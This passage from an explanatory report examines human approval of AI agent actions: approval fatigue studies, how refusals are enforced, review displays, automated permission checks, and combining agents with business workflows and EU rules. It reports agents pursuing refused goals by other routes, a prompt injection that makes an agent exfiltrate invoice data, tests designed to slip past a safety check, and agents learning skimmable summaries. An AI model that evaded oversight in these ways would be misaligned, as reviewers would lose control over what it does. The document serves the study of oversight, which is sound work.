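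The design has other limits. It assumes that the transaction manager, the plan checker, the adapter and the ledger software are trustworthy. It works only if the agent cannot access the credentials for the protected action, but coding agents that run with their user's access rights often can. It allows only one decision-maker per gate, so it would need an extension to support the four-eyes rule. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures show how often material recurred, not how often a firm could validly reuse an approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

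Existing products provide some of these checks. GitHub can tie an approval to the exact changes in a program, and workflow engines can enforce the order of steps. Permission prompts in coding agents stop an action before it runs, but they leave no record that a later program can check. A firm that already stores the evidence and checks it before each payment would gain little from the new design.

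### What a refusal forbids

In Microsoft's purchasing workflow, a manager who does not approve a request can either reject it, which forbids the purchase, or return it for changes, which means a different version might be acceptable. Each option has its own route, so the software does not have to infer which one the manager meant.

A rejection blocks the protected action only if the designer has built the workflow correctly. Deng and colleagues ran 59 public n8n workflows with each possible answer and found that four (6.8%) carried out the protected action after a rejection. Three never checked the answer, so they sent the customer a reply, queued a video or published a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved". The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so the percentage may not apply to others. Tang and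 colleagues counted workflows with human control by checking only for an approval step, so their method would include all four.

The agents in the simulated shop did better at obeying refusals. Deng and colleagues gave three models 100 cases each, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The agents carried out none of the 300 refused actions, but they left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. Some agents asked again for permission they already had, though at least one had a good reason, because the price had changed. These results are not directly comparable with those for n8n, since the tasks were different and the n8n workflows came from many designers.

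An agent that obeys a refusal may still look for another way to reach the same goal. This is useful after an ordinary error, such as a website that does not load, but it may be wrong after a refusal. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that an agent optimised to complete a task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle.

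OpenAI therefore makes Codex distinguish between the two. When the automated reviewer refuses an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise it must stop and ask the user. In a snapshot from inside OpenAI, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of these cases and asked the user in the other three.

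"Materially safer" is a reasonable test when the objection is to the method. It does not help if the person objects to the goal, because a safer way to pay a bill that the firm does not owe is still wrong. A refusal should therefore make clear which of the two it forbids:

| What the clerk objects to | What the clerk could write | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| The method | "Don't use an express transfer. An ordinary one is fine." | Propose an ordinary transfer |
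| The timing | "Don't pay until the goods have arrived." | Check the delivery record, then ask again |
| The goal | "We don't owe this. Don't pay it in any form." | Leave the invoice unpaid and continue with other work |

The harness should enforce the same distinction. If it blocks only the exact payment the clerk refused, a payment of a different amount counts as a new request. If the clerk objects to the goal, the harness should block every payment for that invoice until the clerk withdraws the refusal.

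Some systems avoid the problem by ending the run. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a rejection terminates the operation. This is safe, but an agent working through thirty invoices should not have to abandon all of them because a clerk refused one. Claude Code and Codex let the agent continue until it has been refused three times in a row. Claude Code then asks the user to take over the approvals, while Codex ends the current turn.

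Silence is neither an approval nor a refusal, as with a missed deadline in a workflow. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for agents, counts a run as unsafe if the agent treats a missing reply as consent to a decision that needs human approval. OpenAI tells Codex that a timed-out review does not prove the action is unsafe. So if the clerk does not reply, the agent has no reason to tell the supplier that the firm has refused to pay.

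## How carefully people review what agents ask them to approve

An approval gate stops a harmful action only if the reviewer notices that it is harmful. Someone who has approved forty sensible commands may well approve the forty-first without reading it. This decline in attention as requests accumulate is called approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability, and Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it on purpose.

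### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment on how carefully people review what agents ask them to approve. The 1,053 paid professional testers knew only that they were in a coding study, and they used a test environment that contained none of their own work. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

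The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, the reviewing model in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the model's check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check caught but only 5% of those it missed. The testers and the model therefore tended to miss the same commands, which makes each a weaker backup for the other.

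Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results stayed level. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with agents. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failures. It may explain even less than these figures suggest, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

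The testers had little reason to protect the code, since it was not theirs and they would not have to repair it. Developers working on their own projects may read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The 89% is hard to judge because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

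### Permission requests in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment in which the right answers were known is more informative. After 50 prompts, its testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse. The two groups are different people, but the comparison suggests that reviewers late in a session barely distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

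Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which is almost the same as permitting everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

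*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains, which even an alert reviewer cannot judge from the prompt.

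Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual and automated approval, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval.

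This does not show that automated approval prevents harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions were also not representative of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would have caused serious harm, even though the two modes were equally safe.

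*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. That could be reasonable if the action is reading a project file. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

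*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Time pressure also affected how closely they looked. The researchers warn that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may be tired. This is a good argument against offering "don't ask again" after a long series of prompts, when a tired user is most likely to accept it.

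### Finding mistakes in an agent's record

A reviewer with more time can read the record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

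In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Most found the record of the agent's steps too long and repetitive.

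The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A short written account linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | What the answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% |

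The specification did best, but each display came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent looked up prices but not that one of them was a guess.

In the last study, the researchers compared the original display with a new one that added the specification to the full record and linked the two, using balanced sets of tasks. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants who missed an error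 were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The new display saved time and may have produced misplaced trust. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. The researchers prepared the highlights and checklists by hand, and software that generates them would probably make more mistakes.

Participants in this study caught 54% of the wrong answers, about four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The tasks were very different, and so were the conditions, since checking was the participants' only job and half of the answers were wrong.

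### Where developers put their effort

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, another Microsoft study, asked 17 developers how they oversee coding agents. They found four forms of oversight, which differ mainly in when they happen:

- Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits and write standing instructions, such as a list of things it may never delete.
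- They then plan with the agent, often dividing the work into small pieces that they can test separately.
- While it works, they can watch its actions and stop it.
- Afterwards, they review the result.

Participants talked most about the final review and rarely watched the agent at work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Permission prompts, however, appear while the agent is working, when these developers were least attentive.

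The final review was also hard for developers. They found it slow to understand code they had not written, and after each correction they felt they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else. So they took shortcuts, each of which can fail.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as an account of what it did | Agents skip, reorder and add steps |
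| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is right | The tests may not cover everything in the plan, as in Felder and colleagues' study |
| Skimming the output and the agent's summary | A guessed price looks the same as one the agent found |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The reviewer cannot recognise the mistakes, and a second agent that agrees may have made the same one |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers also put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code that other people's work depended on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The findings may not apply widely, as 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents now take on much longer tasks, so it is riskier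 to ignore them while they work.

### The argument that oversight wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in four steps that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

1. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people have to judge its actions as it works.
2. This is very demanding. Users have to pursue their own goal while they assess each request, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects, and the agent produces text faster than they can read it. They fall back on quick habits.
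3. The more work the agent does, the less practice people get. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because it leaves operators least prepared for the rare cases in which the system needs them most.
4. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals count as successes. Agents may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes review worse still.

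The evidence for the second step is good. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, and in interviews, developers at Microsoft and elsewhere described the habits that Mitchell and colleagues have in mind. However, the interviews are not independent support, because Passi is an author of both the interview study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

The third step is much less certain. The fall from 17% to 5% happened within one session, and a rested reviewer might start at 17% again the next day. None of the studies described here followed reviewers for months to see whether their skills declined. Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is about other activities, such as writing essays with a language model. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, which does not look like a steady loss of attention. The fourth step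 is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential problem and gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee in this way.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They agree that tools can help, but say that people still have to read explanations attentively and that explanations may themselves inspire unwarranted trust. The last Microsoft experiment supports this point.

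Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Developers could make reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or group related actions into one review. Firms could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar people from giving approvals they would benefit from. They could also plant known errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, which is essentially what Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents.

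### Reviewers in workflows

People who review cases in a workflow probably face a similar problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues discuss research on it in systems much simpler than agents. They also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. A clerk whose form already shows "€14,800, matches order" is at risk of both.

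An agent's proposal can also narrow what the reviewer looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people complete tasks on websites designed to manipulate them, for example with boxes ticked in advance. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised a recording of an agent in another eight. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. They avoided the ticked boxes in 80% of cases, compared with 33% for people working alone.

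But supervisors noticed less of the page. One said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones." Similarly, a clerk whose form shows one suggested order for an invoice may never look for a better match. Much of the supervisors' success came from ending a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which works less well if the harmful action looks ordinary.

Workflow reviewers do have some advantages. They usually review the same kind of case every day, with a form designed for it, and reviewing is their main task at that moment. A workflow can also send them cases that are much more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, 20 of the 80 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, or one in four, contained an error. If the firm sent all 1,000 invoices, only 3% would contain an error, and a clerk would have far more reason to expect the next invoice to be fine.

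That example assumed that the reviewer catches every error. A more realistic version of the rule is that a review is worth its cost if

probability of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss from the error > cost of the review

If a review costs €4 and an uncaught error costs €100, a reviewer who catches every error is worth using when the chance of an error exceeds 4%. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the chance has to exceed 8%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would have to exceed 29%, although that catch rate comes from different work and should not be applied to invoices. A firm can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by slipping a few known errors into the queue, as long as the software blocks those payments.

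### Fewer requests

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and finds in a simulation that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the agent less safe. The reason is simple:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share that reach the reviewer × share of those the reviewer refuses

A reviewer who sees every action might soon pass 50 prompts and refuse 5% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's experiment. A filter that sends the reviewer 60% of the dangerous actions, but few harmless ones, might keep the refusal rate at 17%. The reviewer would then stop about 10% of all dangerous actions, twice as many as without the filter, even though the other 40% would run without review. At the same 17% refusal rate, a filter that sent on about 29% of dangerous actions (5 ÷ 17) would stop as many as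 having the reviewer see everything.

This assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline. An experiment found no such benefit, but it was short. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

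| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model for 8 harmless actions, the person for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Removing eight harmless requests did not make people refuse more of the remaining ones. However, 18 requests in a few minutes are probably too few to tire anyone. The experiment also provides little evidence about automated blocking, since the model could only allow an action or pass it to a person for approval, and it passed on all seven unrequested actions.

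The group that set its own rules did worst. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When later asked for approval, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Part of this gap arises because people who had chosen "never" were no longer asked, so the people still answering were more permissive on average. That cannot explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already been careful, but Yan's experiment cannot confirm this. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended.

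### Better evidence

Even the more alert testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so besides being asked less often, reviewers need to see why an action is dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hostile note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction.

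The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four designs. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
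| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last design, a sentence above the buttons explained that the attachment came from the full invoice data and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to compare this with the instructions to determine whether it was allowed.

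Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further drop in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The adjusted difference is 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement also made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of steps. With both the log and the statement, participants approved 7 of 30 such requests.

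Better evidence takes longer to read. At the median times, reviewing 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined effect. Few people would keep that up for routine commands, so a firm that wants reviewers to read the evidence also has to send them fewer requests.

Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made participants unusually suspicious. Even with the plainest prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, refused it 13.6% of the time. The people and the requests also differed, but rare dangers are generally harder to catch. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend testing different proportions of unsafe requests.

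### A different reviewer

An automated check avoids reviewer fatigue, and it is the only remedy here with a large measured advantage over people. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its check with artificial examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded while the check was on, but this mostly reflects the models' own resistance, since on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check.

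A check can also be much simpler to explain than a model's judgement. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files came from which data and compares each proposed action with the user's restrictions. Blocking every action that the check flagged or could not assess reduced runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small model as the agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. The check works only if the software records everything relevant. When some records were missing, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%.

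The other option is to have a different person review the request. Someone who did not set the task has less interest in seeing it finished and may question an assumption that its owner takes for granted. But a second person who sees the same command with no explanation, after reviewing fifty other commands, will probably approve it too.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on, even though people caught so little in the experiment. Such changes, however, are fairly rare, and the person responsible for the system has a strong reason to read them. That person may also know things that aren't in any command or log, such as that nobody should touch the database tonight because the finance team is closing its books.

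## Combining fixed human steps with agents

A firm can combine a workflow and an agent in one process. In the invoice example, a fixed form suits the manager's approval of a large payment, while an agent is better at finding out why a supplier has charged an extra €2,400. A firm that uses both has to decide which one controls the process at each point.

### Who performs the work and who directs it

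Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, separate two roles. One actor performs an activity, such as registering an invoice, and another directs the process by determining what happens next and seeing the case through to the end. A person, rule-based software or an agent can fill either role, giving nine combinations. The table applies them to the invented firm.

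| | A person performs | Fixed software performs | An agent performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person directs** | The clerk rings the warehouse | The clerk runs a search for duplicate invoices | The clerk asks an agent to look into a mismatch |
| **Rules direct** | The workflow sends a manager an approval form | The workflow compares the invoice with the order | The workflow hands a mismatch to an agent |
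| **An agent directs** | The agent asks the clerk to inspect the goods | The agent starts the firm's payment process | The agent gives part of the work to another agent |

Dumas and colleagues classify an activity by its main actor, so they still call it manual if software fills in an invoice form and an employee registers it. The employee in such a case may contribute very little, because people readily accept a system's suggestions.

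A firm can also choose whether people check agents or agents check people. In one example, an agent prepares investment recommendations and a bank employee approves them. In another, an employee handles a difficult customer call while an agent checks for tone and compliance with company policy. The second arrangement doesn't rely on a human reviewer who may be tired, although the agent can miss things too. Both examples come from a position paper based on a keynote talk, so it offers useful distinctions but no evidence about which arrangement works best.

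The three most important ways to combine human steps with agents are to give an agent one task within a workflow, to let an agent call a workflow as a tool, and to let an agent direct the whole process within set limits.

### An agent inside a workflow

*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes an "agentic task" for BPMN diagrams. The researchers built it into SemTalk, a modelling product from the company where three of the four work. The designer gives the task a prompt, a language model and a set of tools. When the process reaches the task, the agent works in its usual loop until it finishes, then writes its result into the process's variables. A gateway tests those variables against a fixed condition and selects the next step. Human approvals remain ordinary user tasks.

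The diagram therefore determines when the agent works and what happens next, but the agent chooses how to do the work. In the formula for workflows, the designer's rule d is unchanged, but the answer o now comes from an agent that may have taken twenty actions to produce it. A person who talks to the agent during the task can change o but not d.

Information can easily get lost when the agent returns its result to the process. Suppose the clerk tells the agent that the freight is payable only after delivery. A gateway cannot interpret that sentence, so the process needs a variable such as "payment condition", with the values "none", "delivery" and "other". Without one, the condition is lost when the task ends, much as it was on the form with two buttons. The value "other" should send the case to a person, because the designer cannot list every condition in advance.

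Commercial products already combine fixed steps with agents. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many established automation platforms now have blocks that call agents, for instance to draft replies to customers or route messages to the right employee. One platform offers agent calls as elements of a BPMN diagram. These workflows typically start on a schedule or in response to an event and then run unattended, so nobody checks the agent's work unless the designer adds a human step. Designers rarely added one in the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues studied.

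### A workflow as an agent's tool

The second arrangement reverses the roles. Other agents can call SemTalk's "agentic participants" as tools. Such a tool may run a single agent or a whole BPMN process with its own services, agents and human tasks. The calling agent makes the same kind of call in either case, without having to distinguish between them.

For example, the invoice agent could have a tool called "pay supplier". Calling it would start a process that checks whether the firm has already paid, sends any payment above €10,000 to a manager, and transfers the money only after approval. The agent chooses whether and when to request the payment, but it cannot skip the manager as long as it has no other access to the bank. The process can also fetch the invoice and the delivery record itself, so the manager does not have to rely on the agent's account of them.

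However, an agent that can't see this process may expect an answer within seconds. If the manager takes two days, the agent may call the tool again and send the manager a second request for the same invoice. The tool should therefore reply immediately with a reference number and the status "awaiting approval", and refuse a second request for the same invoice. If the manager rejects the payment, the tool should give the agent the reason.

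An agent may also start a process that contains another agent, which starts a further process. If each level has its own approval step, one invoice can produce several requests, which adds to approval fatigue. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that calls which can start business processes need authorisation and an audit trail.

SemTalk's implementation shows that both arrangements are feasible, but not how well they work. Fillies and colleagues leave systematic evaluation to future work. That evaluation would include testing whether parallel branches and human tasks still behave correctly after the software translates a diagram into a running program.

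### An agent that directs the process within limits

In the third arrangement, agents can decide freely within a frame, which is a set of rules and restrictions, and no diagram fixes the order of the steps. Calvanese and colleagues propose this arrangement in their research manifesto on agentic business process management and call it framed autonomy.

They distinguish two kinds of frame. An operational frame specifies steps. For example, when an agent rejects a student's late assignment, it must look up the student's name, record it in a database and send an email. A normative frame specifies what the agent must or must not do, such as never deleting a rejected assignment without telling the student. Under that rule, the agent may send the email before or after updating the database.

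The formula for agents needs one addition:

next action ~ p(action | goal, history, feedback), with action ∈ F(history)

The sign "∈" means "is one of", and F(history) is the set of actions the frame permits after what has happened so far. If the firm prohibits payment before delivery, paying the invoice is in F(history) only once the history contains a delivery record. An approval can add an action to this set, while a correction changes the goal or the feedback, which makes some permitted actions more likely.

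A set of permitted actions can prevent an agent from doing something, but can't require it to act. In the example, an agent that keeps the rejected assignment and never contacts the student breaks no rule. To ensure the student is told, the frame also needs a deadline or a condition that the agent cannot finish until it has sent the email.

In the manifesto's main example, a buyer agent regularly asks suitable suppliers for quotations, compares their offers and chooses one. The supplier agents must then deliver within the time set by the contract. Calvanese and colleagues use "agent" for people as well as software, so a human buyer could deal with an automated supplier, or the reverse. Each agent can also have its own limits, such as serving only one region. A legal agent might check the contracts without knowing the rest of the process.

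A person in this system is one of the participants, not just a reviewer at a fixed step. But the example does not specify when an automated buyer needs a person's consent to award a contract. The manifesto lists the broader question of when an agent should return control to a person among its open challenges.

It does suggest that some rules could stay in conventional software. For instance, agents might be able to create and pay purchase orders only through a central system that enforces the four-eyes rule. A firm could also divide an overall spending limit among its agents. If four buyer agents share €100,000 a month equally, each can spend €25,000 without checking with the others. This keeps total spending within the limit, but one agent may have to stop and ask for more money while the others have plenty left.

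The manifesto also proposes conversational actionability, an agent's ability to connect a conversation to actions in the process. It lists four functions, which the table applies to the invented firm.

| Function | What the agent does | What the clerk could type |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Reports on the process or its current cases | "Which invoices are waiting for delivery?" |
| Recommend | Suggests how to handle a case | "What should we do about this late supplier?" |
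| Create | Drafts a model of a process from what people know and from existing data | "Draw up a process for freight disputes" |
| Execute | Moves a case to a new state | "Send this invoice for payment" |

A clerk could also use conversation to change priorities or the process itself. This would let the clerk affect far more than a fixed form does, so the software would need to check more carefully what the clerk is allowed to do. Calvanese and colleagues call a change to a single case "adaptation" and a lasting change "evolution". A sensible rule would let clerks adapt their own cases but require the process owner's consent for evolution.

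Most of this is still a proposal. The manifesto deliberately leaves open how to implement frames and conversational actionability, although it says existing research can already provide parts of them. *Agent-Native Applications* comes closer to a working version. It describes an application whose specification lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and limits how the agents may rearrange them. One program controls changes to this structure and another intercepts the agents' interactions, so the limits do not depend on the agents restraining themselves. A prototype demonstrates selected parts of the design, including human oversight and limited changes to the structure.

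### What companies had deployed by late 2025

Most deployed agents were close to the first arrangement in *Measuring Agents in Production*, which collected its data between April and November 2025. Of the 20 teams in its case studies, 16 used structured workflows. Only one let an agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

The researchers also surveyed people who build agents. Among 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened (one passage says "fewer than 10"), and 47% ran fewer than five. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on the 68% figure, and this sample was not random, since many respondents came through professional networks and events about agents. The researchers advise against treating the results as fixed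 estimates of how common each practice is.

An agent may take few steps without being closely supervised. An assistant that answers an employee's question in three steps and then waits for another question may have the same step count as an agent that stops for approval after three steps. In the interviews, however, teams said they deliberately limited the steps because the problems were complex, the agents' planning was unpredictable and long runs took too much time.

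One of the 16 is the medical system mentioned earlier, which prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. In this system, an agent works within three fixed stages. A language model scores the system's confidence in each output, and experts receive the outputs with low scores plus a random sample of those with high scores.

Without the random sample, the team would learn about mistakes only later, for example when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. In the earlier invoice example, 10 errors with high confidence scores remained among the 920 invoices that nobody reviewed. Checking a random 2% of those invoices would take almost two hours a day and find about one error a week. That would prevent very few wrong payments, but over several months it would show whether errors were becoming more common.

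*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) reports newer figures from a single company, Zafin, a maker of banking software that tried out its own agent system. People intervened 2.9 times per request on average, with a median of 2, mainly to steer, clarify and review. Each request took an average of 7.8 cycles of work by the system and people.

| Software product | Cycles per request | Human interventions per request |
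|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Negotiating deals with clients | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Requests for the second product took more cycles but slightly fewer interventions, so longer work did not always need more human help. These figures can't be compared with those in the 2025 survey to show a trend, because a cycle is not the same as a step in the survey. Limits on steps may have loosened since the survey, at least in programming, where the longest turns in Claude Code almost doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026.

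### What the law requires and what firms choose

The teams surveyed in 2025 seem to have restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable. Technical performance was the top development priority for 38% of teams, compliance for 17%, and governance for 3%. In regulated sectors, the law can also be a reason for fixed steps.

According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

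The article requires a fixed human check only for remote biometric identification, not for every action. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

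The European Commission's *AI Act* includes credit scoring and software that sorts job applications in its overview of high-risk uses, but does not mention ordinary invoice processing. So Article 14 probably won't require anyone to approve the €14,800 payment. The firm's €10,000 limit is its own choice, unless some other rule requires it.

A more specific rule already applies to consumer credit. Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to human intervention if a lender assesses their creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data. They can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists 20 November 2026 as the date of application.

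The lender has to provide human intervention only if the consumer asks for it. A designer can foresee the request but not when it will arrive, so BPMN's event sub-process suits it well. The request could start a fixed branch that sends the case to an employee, whichever step the main process has reached. An agent could collect the documents for the employee, but an answer from the agent alone would not be human intervention.

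| Situation | What these EU rules require | What a firm could choose to add |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Probably no human step | A manager's approval above €10,000 |
| Automated credit assessment | Human intervention if the consumer asks, and effective oversight of credit scoring from December 2027 | An employee's review of every refusal |
| Sorting job applications | Effective oversight from December 2027 | A recruiter's review of every rejected application |
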